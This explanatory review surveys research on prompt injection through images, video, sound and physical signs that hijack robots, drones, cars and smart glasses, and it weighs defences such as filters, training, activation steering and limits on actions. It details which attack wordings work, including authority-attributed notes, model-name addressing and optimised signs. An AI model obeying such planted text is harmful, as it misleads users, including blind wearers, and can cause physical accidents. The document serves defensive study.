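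Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Hijacks Vision*, placed false captions on every frame, so a model would see them whichever frames it sampled. In one video, a person opened a refrigerator twice, but the caption gave the number as three. Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered correctly in 60 to 73% of cases, depending on the source of the videos, compared with 27 to 50% for Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model.

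There is far less evidence for prompt injection through video than through still images. Researchers have used images to trigger exact tool calls on several commercial models and to steal data through finished products. The tests described here that put commands in video frames or soundtracks used small Qwen models, and none involved a tool call.

### Live cameras and shared screens

In a live session, a user can talk to an assistant while sharing a camera feed or their screen. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) describes a classroom where Gemini received children's speech along with a browser tab showing their programming project. If the tab had contained a stranger's comment or an advertisement, the model would have received that too.

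*PerceptFence* (2026) identifies screen sharing as a direct route for prompt injection and includes on-screen instructions in its benchmark, but the benchmark is synthetic. Direct tests on live sessions with Gemini or ChatGPT are hard to find. The Comet screenshot attack is probably the closest demonstration.

*EgoVoice* (2026) fed video to Gemini's live interface at one frame per second, with each frame resized to 768 by 768 pixels. At that size, a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen would keep only about 28% of its pixels, so small print might become unreadable.

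The live interfaces from Google and OpenAI also responded mainly when the user spoke. During physical tasks in which people were mostly silent, Gemini averaged 0.25 spoken responses per session and OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 averaged 0.79. An instruction on the screen might therefore have no effect until the user next spoke, and by then it might have disappeared from view. The model could still act on it if the earlier frames remained in its context.

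## Tests with printed signs and wearable cameras

An attacker can print an instruction and put it up where a camera on a robot or a pair of glasses will record it. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) calls this environmental indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need access to the device or the user's account, but the instruction has to be readable in the camera's image.

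### What a sign has to survive

A sign twice as far away takes up a quarter as much of the picture, so its letters soon become too small to read. Viewing the sign at an angle squeezes them, a moving camera blurs them, and dim light adds noise. The device may also shrink or compress the picture before the model receives it.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, measured several of these effects with a small vehicle that sent its camera images to a server-based model that chose its next movement. They put printed messages on objects such as paper bags and posters, and counted an attack as successful if the model's reply contained the attacker's target word.

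| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre away | 93% | 99% | 81% |
| 3 metres | 82% | 89% | 50% |
| 5 metres | 36% | 28% | 5% |
| Seen from 45 degrees to the side | 69% | 70% | 53% |
| Seen from 60 degrees to the side | 12% | 31% | 3% |
| At night | 95% | 97% | 55% |
| Strong blur from driving over rough grass | 30% | 39% | 25% |

Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to changes in viewpoint, but it mostly failed at 60 degrees. Volunteers rated the text's legibility at that angle 3 out of 5, so people could probably still read some of the text that the models no longer followed.

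The messages addressed the model by the name the researchers had given it. In a small preliminary test with four models, two followed a message without a name, none followed one with the wrong name, and all four followed one with the right name. A commercial assistant's name is usually public.

Small pixel changes are much harder to deliver on paper. Suppose an attacker prints a poster in which each pixel is randomly 8 levels brighter or darker than it should be. From far enough away, each camera pixel covers a block of $n \times n$ printed pixels and records their average, which reduces a typical change from $\varepsilon$ to about

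$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n^2}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{n}.$$

If each camera pixel averages a 4 by 4 block of printed pixels, random changes of 8 levels shrink to about 2, and the printer's colour errors could easily hide them. A letter stroke 20 printed pixels wide would still be 5 camera pixels wide and keep most of its contrast. Calculated perturbations often rely on fine detail too, so averaging can also weaken them, even though they aren't random.

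An attacker can use larger patterns and allow for distortion when calculating them. Sadasivan and colleagues allowed for distortion when calculating noise to be played over the air. By 2018, researchers had fooled image classifiers with physical patterns on stop signs. There is less evidence that such patterns work against assistants that write sentences, and most of it comes from digital images.

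### Signs that redirect drones and cars

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, designed signs to attack vehicles that use a vision-language model to make decisions. They had a language model propose short messages, tried them on the target model and kept about ten. A search program then tested combinations of message and colour, kept the most successful ones and generated more like them. The method needs only black-box access, but the researchers assumed that the attacker knows the vehicle's task and system prompt.

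The researchers tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B, a small open model, on three tasks. A drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, a second drone had to find a police car, and a car had to decide what to do in traffic. They inserted the signs digitally into simulated scenes for the drones and real street photographs for the car. The table shows how often the model made the attacker's choice in images that the search had not used.

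| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o: without / with sign | InternVL: without / with sign |
|---|---|---|
| Land on the crowded roof | 0% / 71% | 22% / 52% |
| Mistake an ordinary car for the police car | 0% / 91% | 15% / 67% |
| Make a chosen driving decision | 2% / 82% | 33% / 51% |

InternVL often made the wrong choice even when no sign was present, so its last figure is only 18 percentage points higher than its rate without a sign. GPT-4o's results are much clearer.

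The wording mattered more than the colours. In the original landing images, a poorly chosen message in optimised colours worked 6% of the time on GPT-4o. Better messages in plain colours worked 26% of the time, and optimising both raised this to 73%. A sign designed for one view worked 84% of the time on that view but 48% of the time on new images, so an attacker who can't predict where the drone will be is better off designing the sign for many views.

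The same paper tested a white-box pixel patch on the landing task with LLaVA. A patch covering 5.5% of the image raised the rate of wrong landings from 0% to 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to 40%. This suggests that words are more practical, but the comparison is indirect because the success rates for words come from other models. The patches were also digital, so the test didn't measure how printing would affect them.

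In a physical trial, Burbano and colleagues parked one small robot car in front of another, so the second car's model should have told it to stop. They then added a printed sign with an instruction to go ahead. On GPT-4o, the share of wrong decisions rose from 4% to 88% with the sign on the parked car and to 93% with the sign beside it. On InternVL, the share rose from 17% to 54% with the sign on the car and to 42% with the sign beside it. One GPT-4o reply included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still told the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

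These percentages come from photographs taken with the car's camera under different conditions. They show that the model could still read the printed words in the photographs, and that it then gave the wrong command. Burbano and colleagues don't report how often the car drove into the obstacle.

The researchers tested a complete flight in a simulator. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. When the roof with debris had a sign saying it was safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs, even though its height and viewing angle changed continuously.

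A sign that wrongly calls a roof safe is a false statement, not an order, and a person might believe it too. But a person would probably give more weight to the visible debris.

### Notes on a robot's worktable

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested which kinds of message work as attacks. They placed printed notes on a table with baskets, toy fruit and vegetables, and photographed the scene from above. Each model received a photograph and a command to put fruit in the blue basket, and had to plan a robot arm's actions. The attacks succeeded in 27% of trials on GPT-4o, 29% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% on Qwen3-VL-32B. A note with a harmless greeting never caused a wrong choice.

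Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes attributed to an operator, a control system or a safety authority worked in 57 to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Notes with a different sorting rule worked only when the user's command had also stated a rule, in 20% of trials on GPT-4o and 38% on Gemini. A more detailed command therefore didn't protect the robot, and may have given the note a rule to replace.

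In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its explanation, so the models had evidently read the notes and treated them as valid instructions. When attacks failed, the explanations usually didn't mention the note, especially on GPT-4o. Samarakoon and colleagues suspect that Qwen resisted mainly because it attended less to text, in which case a more prominent note might work better.

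The study has 5,670 trials but only 63 different photographs, and the arm never moved during the trials. The researchers repeated each combination of photograph, command and model ten times at the setting that makes answers vary least. The results are good evidence about these notes in this workspace, but weaker evidence about other robots and rooms.

Text can also mislead a robot without giving it an instruction. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) put stickers naming household objects in a simulated home. The robot used CLIP to identify objects and stored the results in a map, so a wrong label could persist after the sticker was out of view. The attack succeeded in 68% of 59 runs, and in some of these the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object. The researchers had added CLIP because the robot's original detector didn't respond to written labels, so the result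 applies only to robots that identify objects in a similar way. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines how text in the scene can make a robot's model reason for too long and react late.

### Smart glasses and the people who wear them

In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied glasses that answer questions about what the wearer sees. A blind person might ask such glasses whether it is safe to walk ahead. Someone could cause a fall by putting a sign near the stairs that says the path is flat, even though the model has no tools and only answers questions.

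The researchers assumed that the attacker can guess what people ask in a particular place, such as near an exit, but doesn't know the exact question. They tested six goals:

- make the model refuse to analyse the scene
- give the wrong direction to an exit
- hide the danger of stairs
- describe a person negatively
- describe an event negatively
- include an offensive word

GPT-5.2 wrote candidate messages of up to 15 words. The researchers tried these on digital images with sample questions and kept the most effective. They then tested 12 models on 600 images, 100 for each goal, and GPT-5.2 judged the answers. For the exit task, an attack counted only if the model gave the wrong direction without saying that it came from the planted text. This test is stricter than looking for a target word. It excludes answers that reveal their source, since a user who sees the source might become suspicious.

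The highest digital success rate was 96%. Attacks worked best when they targeted a decision, such as which way to go, and less well when they tried to make the model biased or offensive. Messages that scored well in the first step also succeeded more often than those that scored badly, so the results apply to an attacker who has tested messages in advance.

For the physical tests, the researchers put printed messages in real indoor scenes, took more than 200 photographs with Meta's smart glasses, and sent the photographs to the same 12 models. The table shows the success rates for six of the models on bright photographs taken from up to 2 metres away.

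| Model | Refusal | Wrong exit | Hidden stairs | Negative view of a person | Negative view of an event | Offensive word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 8% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 23% | 88% | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 54% | 0% | 92% | 31% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0% | 62% | 54% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
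| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 0% | 23% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Nearly all the rates are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that each one comes from about 26 photographs. The 100% rates could therefore easily be 90% in a larger test. The paper's abstract gives 60% as the highest physical rate. That doesn't match these results, but it may be an average over the six goals.

Distance again had the largest effect. Averaged over the goals, the rate for Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 67% at 1 metre to 29% at 2.5 metres, and GPT-4o's fell from 26% to zero. Dim light and a view from 45 degrees usually made less difference.

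At 1 metre, Li and colleagues measured a 26% success rate against GPT-4o, far below the 93% that Ling and colleagues measured. Ling and colleagues used messages that included the model's name and asked for a simple output, and they counted any reply containing the target word as a success. Li and colleagues had more varied goals and a stricter judge. Differences in print size may also have contributed, so a success rate at 1 metre is hard to interpret without these details.

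Li and colleagues also tried text in Chinese or German, which a wearer might not understand, and fluorescent ink that appears only under ultraviolet light. They didn't report results for these messages separately from those for ordinary English ones. A person could see the ink glow once the attacker switched on the light, so the ink would mainly help the attacker choose when the message appears.

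### Stronger models were not reliably safer

Li and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning doesn't necessarily protect a model. In their physical tests at 1 metre, the larger model did worse than the smaller one in every pair from the same series:

| Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 7% | Qwen2.5-VL-72B: 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B: 29% | Qwen3-VL-235B: 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini: 12% | GPT-4o: 26% |
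| Claude Haiku 4.5: 12% | Claude Sonnet 4: 14% |

The difference between the two Claude models is too small to mean much, and the models are from different generations. Larger models may also read small or distorted text better, so these results don't show that reasoning itself makes a model more vulnerable. To test that, researchers would need to run the same model with more and less reasoning on text it can read equally well in both cases.

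### Blurring suspicious text

The defence in *Devil in the Lens*, called TaCo-Guard, tries to remove planted instructions without hiding useful signs. It finds text with OCR, and a language model scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a malicious instruction. TaCo-Guard then blurs any text that scores above 0.7 before the main model receives the photograph.

This reduced the three 100% rates for Qwen3-VL-235B to 12–15%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals from 100% to 4%. The highest remaining rate was 23%, for Claude Sonnet on the stairs task. Li and colleagues say normal answers are only slightly worse, but they give no figure. A false sign that reads like an ordinary notice could also get a low score, and the attacker could word the message to influence the scoring model.

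Their second defence compares the encoder's output for the original and blurred photographs. Where the two differ unusually widely, it moves the original's features towards those of the blurred version. On the exit task, this cut the success rate from 35% to 8% on Llama 3.2 11B and from 4% to zero on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The defence requires access to the encoder and can't correct text that TaCo-Guard failed to blur.

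### Complete products and models given photographs

*Devil in the Lens* used commercially available glasses only as a camera, and Meta's own assistant did not answer the questions. A finished product might crop or compress the photograph differently, add its own instructions or filter the answer, any of which could change the result.

*Evil Vizier* (2025) comes closest to testing a complete product. It describes proof-of-concept attacks on the assistant in Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, in which the attacker puts stickers on products or shows fake messages on screens. The researchers suggest that the assistant is vulnerable because it uses Meta's Llama models, which they consider generally less powerful than GPT models. This explanation fits poorly with the results in *Devil in the Lens*, where Llama 3.2 11B was among the more resistant models.

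| Test | What the model received | What carried out its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues, main tests | Simulated scenes and street photographs with digital signs | Nothing |
| Burbano and colleagues, complete flight | Images from a simulated drone | The simulated drone |
| Burbano and colleagues, robot car | Photographs of printed signs | No reported collisions |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Photographs of printed notes | Nothing |
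| Ling and colleagues, physical tests | Images from a moving vehicle's camera | A research vehicle controlled by a server |
| Li and colleagues, physical tests | Photographs from Meta's glasses | Nothing |
| *Evil Vizier* | What the wearer of Meta's glasses saw | The glasses' own assistant, which answers the wearer |

None of these tests involved a commercially available self-driving car, delivery drone or household robot. Burbano and colleagues argue that commercial vehicles can run the general-purpose models they tested, but a vehicle may have separate sensors or emergency braking that would override a bad command.

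### Who would see the sign

A printed instruction is visible to bystanders, who can remove it or warn others, though a blind person wearing the camera may not see it. The attacker also has to visit the place and may appear on a security camera. Burbano and colleagues suggest using a screen that shows the message only briefly, or a language that few people nearby understand. GPT-4o followed their signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English.

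The camera also has to point at the sign at the right moment. Ling and colleagues placed the same message at three spots in a scene and had success rates of 70%, 82% and 87%, but the message was in view each time. Li and colleagues also photographed scenes that contained the message. Neither group measured how often a real user's camera would capture the message while the user was asking a relevant question.

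One sign can still affect many people. If 1,000 wearers passed it and 5% asked a question while facing it from a metre away, a success rate of 26% would produce 13 manipulated answers. The 5% is a guess, and GPT-4o's measured success rate at 2.5 metres was zero.

Users can't avoid the risk by having the device ignore all text, because glasses need to read exit signs and a car may need to follow a road worker's sign. Printed instructions can also have protective uses. *SEOYUN* (2026) proposes exam papers designed to make AI glasses refuse to help.

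## Tests of defences

A product can clean an image before the model receives it, change the prompt or the model, or restrict what the assistant can do afterwards. A test of any of these defences also has to measure how well the assistant still answers ordinary questions, since an assistant that ignored all pictures would resist every attack through them. It also matters whether the attackers could adapt to the defence or only repeated attacks designed without it in mind.

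### A benchmark for images, video and sound

Lu and colleagues compared six defences, including their own ARGUS, on the benchmark that Hong and colleagues later used to test planted text cards in videos. The test set has 1,000 samples each of images, videos and audio recordings. An attack succeeds if the model's output contains the random string specified in the planted command.

Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 25.1% of images and 28.2% of videos with Qwen2-VL-7B, and on 12.6% of recordings with Kimi-Audio-7B. It also lowered accuracy on the users' questions from 49.6% to 30.9% for images, from 37.6% to 25.4% for videos and from 65.7% to 45.6% for recordings. Accuracy on recordings fell by 20.1 percentage points, more than the attack success rate, so the planted voice must also have made some answers wrong without making the model follow the attacker's instructions.

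The table shows how often the attack succeeded with each defence, and how accurately the models answered questions about material that contained no attack.

| Defence | Attack success: image / video / audio | Accuracy without an attack: image / video / audio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% / 28.2% / 12.6% | 49.6% / 37.6% / 65.7% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 10.7% / 26.9% / 27.9% | 42.7% / 37.0% / 63.8% |
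| Order to ignore instructions in the material | 31.5% / 32.9% / 28.0% | 49.4% / 36.1% / 65.7% |
| Random noise | 7.6% / 9.6% / 0.0% | 46.8% / 23.3% / 41.0% |
| Editing out the planted text | 0.0% / 1.5% / not tested | 49.3% / 32.9% / not tested |
| Training | 2.3% / 1.6% / 1.4% | 40.7% / 37.2% / 60.9% |
| ARGUS | 0.1% / 0.1% / 0.0% | 49.6% / 37.6% / 65.7% |

### Filtering or editing the material

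OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V, which set out the model's risks and safeguards, described a filter that used OCR to read the words in an uploaded image and checked them for harmful content. This can stop a forbidden request that a user has turned into a picture, but Goodside's faint advertisement for Sephora contains no harmful text for the filter to catch. Distorted lettering can also get past OCR, as it did in jailbreak tests on GPT-4V and in DeepKeep's InkJect.

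A filter can look for instructions instead of harmful content. Li and colleagues used one such filter, TaCo-Guard, to blur suspicious signs in photographs from smart glasses. This kind of filter has to distinguish planted instructions from ordinary ones, such as a notice telling visitors to use another door.

Lu and colleagues tried a more drastic method, using an image-editing model to erase the planted text. This stopped every attack on images, but it took about 13 seconds per image and more than nine minutes per video. On images without an attack, the editing also lowered the accuracy of InternVL3.5-8B, another open model, from 65.5% to 57.2%, perhaps because it erased details that the questions were about.

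Random noise was much faster and stopped all the audio attacks, but it did more damage. It made the recordings so hard to understand that accuracy without an attack fell by 25 percentage points.

### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the system prompt telling the model to watch for injected instructions. In the benchmark, this more than halved the attack success rate for images, made almost no difference for video and more than doubled the rate for audio. A direct order to ignore any instructions in the material raised the rate for all three. Lu and colleagues suspect that such warnings draw the model's attention to the planted command.

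Hong and colleagues later found the same problem with videos on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, where the attack success rate rose from 16% to 30% with a warning and to 36% with an order to ignore instructions. Yet a warning reduced the rate for images from 8.6% to 1.0% on InternVL3.5-8B. In tests by Hou and colleagues, a similar prompt halved the success of spoken questions against SALMONN. Developers who rely on a warning therefore need to test it on the model they use with every type of input, and again after changing the model.

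### Turning untrusted text into pictures

Models usually follow instructions in text more readily than instructions in images, so Zhang and colleagues propose converting untrusted text into images. Their defence, Pictionary, renders every document or tool result as black letters on a white background before the model receives it. The user's request and the developer's instructions remain text.

Pictionary reduced the success rate of three attack messages, which the researchers had also used to test text filters, from between 71 and 88% to 3.6% on each of three models. These messages weren't designed to defeat Pictionary. When the researchers pooled the results of automated searches and human experts who could adapt to the defence, the success rate still fell from 83% to 31% on GPT-5.4 mini and from 78% to 40% on Kimi-K2.6, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite remained almost completely vulnerable.

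The loss in ordinary performance depended on the task. On a customer-service benchmark, success fell by at most 2.1 percentage points. On 100 programming problems, it fell by 9 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10 for GPT-5.4 mini, but did not fall for Kimi-K2.6. Editing code requires the model to copy existing lines exactly, so one misread character can make an otherwise correct solution fail.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Pictionary does not defend against instructions that are already in an image. In a browser assistant that receives both a page's text and a screenshot, Pictionary could weaken attacks in the text but not those in the screenshot.

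### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

Lu and colleagues tested a training defence in which a model learns from attacked samples to prefer the answer to the user's question over the answer the attacker wants. This cut the attack success rate to about 2% or less for all three types of material, but accuracy on harmless images fell by nearly 9 points. The researchers suspect that the training weakened the model's general ability to follow instructions.

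Hong and colleagues developed a method called ERASE that gives the model a more detailed example to follow. During training, they take an attacked image, recording or video and replace the planted instruction with a white patch, silence or black frames. A fixed copy of the original model receives this blanked version, while the model in training receives the attacked one. The training then brings the second model's predictions closer to the first's, by reducing

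$$\ell_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid \bar x,\, y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\, y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $\bar x$ is the input with the blank, $x$ is the attacked input, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. $\pi_0$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the fixed model and the model in training assign to each possible next token. The KL divergence measures how far apart these probabilities are and is zero when they match. The model therefore learns to respond as if the instruction weren't there, while still using the rest of the material. After training, it receives the attacked material without a blank.

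On the same benchmark, ERASE reduced the measured attack success rate to zero for images, audio and video on two Qwen2.5-Omni models. With ERASE, the smaller model was 60.1% accurate on attacked recordings, compared with 60.6% for the original model on harmless ones. The larger model lost about 3 points in the same comparison. The smaller model's score on a separate test of reading text in images fell by less than 3 points, so ERASE did not work simply by stopping it from reading.

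These results come from a favourable setting. Although the attacks were worded differently in training and testing, the planted instructions were always in a separate block of the image or stretch of time. A model could learn to ignore these additions and still follow words on a sign in the middle of a photograph. Hong and colleagues say that blanking an instruction may also remove information the user needs if the two overlap. They also say they haven't tested ERASE against attackers who adapt to it.

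### ARGUS: changing the model's internal activations

ARGUS leaves the model's weights alone and changes its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer calculates while the model writes an answer. Lu and colleagues first gave the model attacked samples followed by either the answer to the user's question or the answer the attacker wanted. They recorded the activations in each layer and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to distinguish the two cases:

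$$P(a) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b).$$

A probe gives the activation $a$ a score of $w \cdot a + b$, which is positive when the probe classifies the model as following the planted instruction. The function $\sigma$ converts the score into a probability. The probes were nearly 100% accurate in most layers.

When the researchers pushed the activations along $-w$, the model followed the user more often, and when they pushed them along $w$, it followed the attacker more often. This shows that the direction influenced what the model did, whereas that accuracy alone might only reflect differences between the two sets of answers. Pushing too hard made the answers worse.

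To limit this damage, the researchers looked for other directions. They trained further probes at right angles to the first, found that several could also distinguish the two cases, and searched for the combination that best preserved correct answers. They then trained a new probe along that combined direction and used it to calculate how far to move each activation:

$$a' = a - \alpha w, \qquad \alpha = \max\left(0,\; \frac{w \cdot a + b + \tau}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\right).$$

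This moves the score to $-\tau$, a typical value when the model is following the user. Suppose the score is 2, $\tau$ is 3 and $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is 0.5. Then $\alpha$ is 10, and the new score is $2 - 10 \times 0.5 = -3$. If the score is already −3 or lower, $\alpha$ is zero and the score stays the same. ARGUS applies a fixed push to the first token of the answer and the calculated push to the rest.

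Before steering, ARGUS uses a probe in an early layer to check whether the input contains an injection, and it leaves the activations unchanged if the probe finds none. After steering, a second probe checks the end of the answer, and ARGUS replaces the answer with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the planted instruction. Without this second check, attacks on images succeeded 4.3% of the time instead of 0.1%. The whole process adds only 3 to 6 milliseconds per sample.

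Accuracy on harmless material didn't change, because the first probe made no mistakes on the test set. On attacked material, accuracy was 46.3% for images, 37.8% for videos and 58.0% for recordings. The undefended models scored about 3 points higher on harmless images and 8 points higher on harmless recordings, but no higher on harmless videos.

Hong and colleagues got much worse results when they tested ARGUS on the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni model. ARGUS still blocked nearly every attack, but the defended model's accuracy on attacked recordings was 33.1%, compared with 60.6% for the undefended model on harmless ones. For images and videos, the loss was about 2 points or less. The researchers also compared the model's predictions with and without the planted voice, and found that ARGUS had removed only a small part of the voice's influence. The model no longer printed the attacker's string, but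 the voice still disrupted its answers.

ARGUS reduced performance most on tasks unrelated to the benchmark. The undefended model solved 75% of a set of school maths problems that contained no attack. It solved 14% with the image version of ARGUS and 3% with the audio version, mainly because the final check replaced most answers with refusals.

Hong and colleagues were promoting a rival method and approximated some of the ARGUS scores, so their figures may make ARGUS look worse than it is. Still, refusing 83 to 96% of answers to harmless maths problems is a serious failure. A developer could probably reduce these refusals by training the final check on more varied tasks or by removing it, but this would let more attacks through.

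### Detectors that face new material

The first probe in ARGUS was highly accurate on test data that resembled its training data. Every attacked sample in the benchmark had an obvious addition, such as a block of text beside the image. Detection is harder when an attacker hides the instruction more carefully or adapts to the detector. For example, the best detector for AudioHijack missed many more altered recordings after a small change to the attack.

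Anthropic uses probes in many of its products to inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In some products it also uses a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. This combination, called auto mode, has an advantage over a probe alone, because an attack that gets past the probe still has to produce a tool call that the classifier allows.

### Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5

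In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported four tests of indirect prompt injection. The table gives the results for Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, with extended thinking switched on. For the last three tests, it shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
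|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% within 15 attempts | 2.0% within 15 attempts | Not reported |
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

The computer-use test is the most relevant to images, because the model works through a graphical interface. In the browser test, the model encountered attacks through screenshots or by reading the page, and Anthropic doesn't report separate rates for the two. The Gray Swan benchmark combines computer use with coding and other tool use. None of the four tests covers commands in sound or video.

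The tests also differed in how far attackers could tailor their attacks. The Gray Swan benchmark replays 1,130 attacks that people developed against other models in a competition. In the coding test, an automated attacker practised on older models. In the computer-use test, it could adapt to the exact test cases. Professional red-teamers, people hired to attack the system, wrote the attacks for the browser test. Anthropic doesn't say whether they could adapt their attacks to auto mode.

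The browser result with auto mode is impressive, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a small weakness. If attacks worked in 2% of similar scenarios, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no successful attacks in a sample of 129 ($0.98^{129}$).

Anthropic also compared its models with other companies' models on the Gray Swan benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government centre and several AI developers, but Anthropic ran the comparison, so an independent repeat would be better evidence of how the companies rank.

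In an earlier browser test, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic reported that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 7.6% with its original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The original safeguards, which the product was already using, made almost no difference.

### What repeated attempts do

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts all fail with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

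Real attempts are rarely independent, though. In the computer-use test, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or about 15, all in one of the 14 scenarios. About 7.5% of attempts in that scenario worked, so an attacker there would be almost certain to succeed within 200 attempts. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 200 independent attempts would have had a 66% chance of breaching each one, and about nine would have been breached.

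The same effect appears in GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the Gray Swan benchmark. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 38%, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

Repeated attempts still made attacks much more likely to succeed against some models. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, so its resistance to text attacks on code didn't extend to the graphical interface.

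A product's owner needs to know both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of situations in which at least one attempt can succeed. The success rate per attempt matters most when an assistant encounters a stranger's image only once, while the share of vulnerable situations matters more when an attacker can practise on their own account before planting the image.

### How far training can be trusted

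The best argument for training is that models have improved quickly. In the browser test without safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% against Opus 4.8 to 3.7% against Opus 5. It was 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 5 but 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5. Those two models were about equally resistant in the coding test, so resistance differs between settings as well as between models from the same company. Developers can apparently improve it, and ERASE suggests that they can do so without making a model much worse at ordinary tasks.

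The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* has an optimistic title, but it also notes that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as David C had argued. Training can make a model much less likely to follow a planted instruction, but can't guarantee that it never will.

The main practical problem is attackers who adapt to the defence. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a strong adaptive attacker gets around essentially all defences that rely on prompts, filters or training. The automated search in *Repeat-After-Me* succeeded on 47% of documents with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic reported a similar result for Opus 4.8, with attackers succeeding in half of the computer-use scenarios. In both tests, the attacker had hundreds of attempts or more.

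Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than real life, because real attackers usually don't know exactly how an assistant is set up and risk being caught if they keep trying. This argument is reasonable for a company's private agent but weaker for a popular browser assistant, which an attacker can install and study at home.

Training can also make models more vulnerable, as happened in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues when models were taught to follow harmless instructions in images. A low measured attack success rate is a good reason to prefer one model over another, but it is not enough to justify letting that model send money or private files without further checks.

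### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

Software outside the model can limit the harm even when an attack succeeds. It enforces a rule about the action, such as blocking emails to unknown addresses. Because it doesn't need to recognise the attack, a new way of hiding instructions doesn't weaken the rule.

The most familiar limit on an agent's actions is user confirmation, which Trail of Bits recommends before sensitive tool calls. Confirmation requests interrupt the user, so an agent that asks about every action saves little time. People who receive many harmless requests are also likely to approve the next one without reading it.

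Asking for confirmation only before sensitive actions reduces interruptions, but the developer has to decide which actions are sensitive. The list of numbers that the coding agent wrote in Ghostcommit would probably have looked like routine work.

The assistant must also be unable to change the settings that control confirmation. Trail of Bits points to earlier attacks on coding agents that avoided confirmation by changing these settings. In the OpenClaw attack in *Repeat-After-Me*, the overwritten configuration file let the agent bypass its security prompts. Making such files read-only would prevent this, but users could then no longer ask the agent to update its settings.

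Another approach is to separate untrusted material from the tools. One model, without access to any tools, could read a photographed receipt and return only an amount and a date. Ordinary software would check that these were a number and a date. A second model, which never received the photograph, would then use them to fill in an expense claim. An instruction to email the user's files couldn't pass through those two fields, though the attacker could still falsify the amount.

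Zhang and colleagues note that controls on how information flows through a system can offer stronger guarantees than other defences, sometimes provable ones, but take a lot of work to build and integrate. These controls also make an assistant less flexible. For example, it could no longer work through a photographed to-do list, because that would require letting the contents of the image determine its actions.

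Least privilege means giving an assistant only the data and tools that a task requires. A program that describes photographs doesn't need access to email, and a coding agent can usually build a web page without reading the project's passwords. Anthropic considers attacks especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act on the user's behalf, since an attacker can then send the data out. Removing either ability prevents that kind of theft.

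Many useful assistants need both, however. One that answers a user's email has to read private messages and send replies. Its developer could restrict replies to people already in the conversation, but the user would have to approve each new recipient, and an attacker who had started the conversation would already be an allowed recipient.

These limits also can't protect someone who acts on a false answer, such as a blind person whose smart glasses describe stairs as a flat path, because there is no tool call to block.
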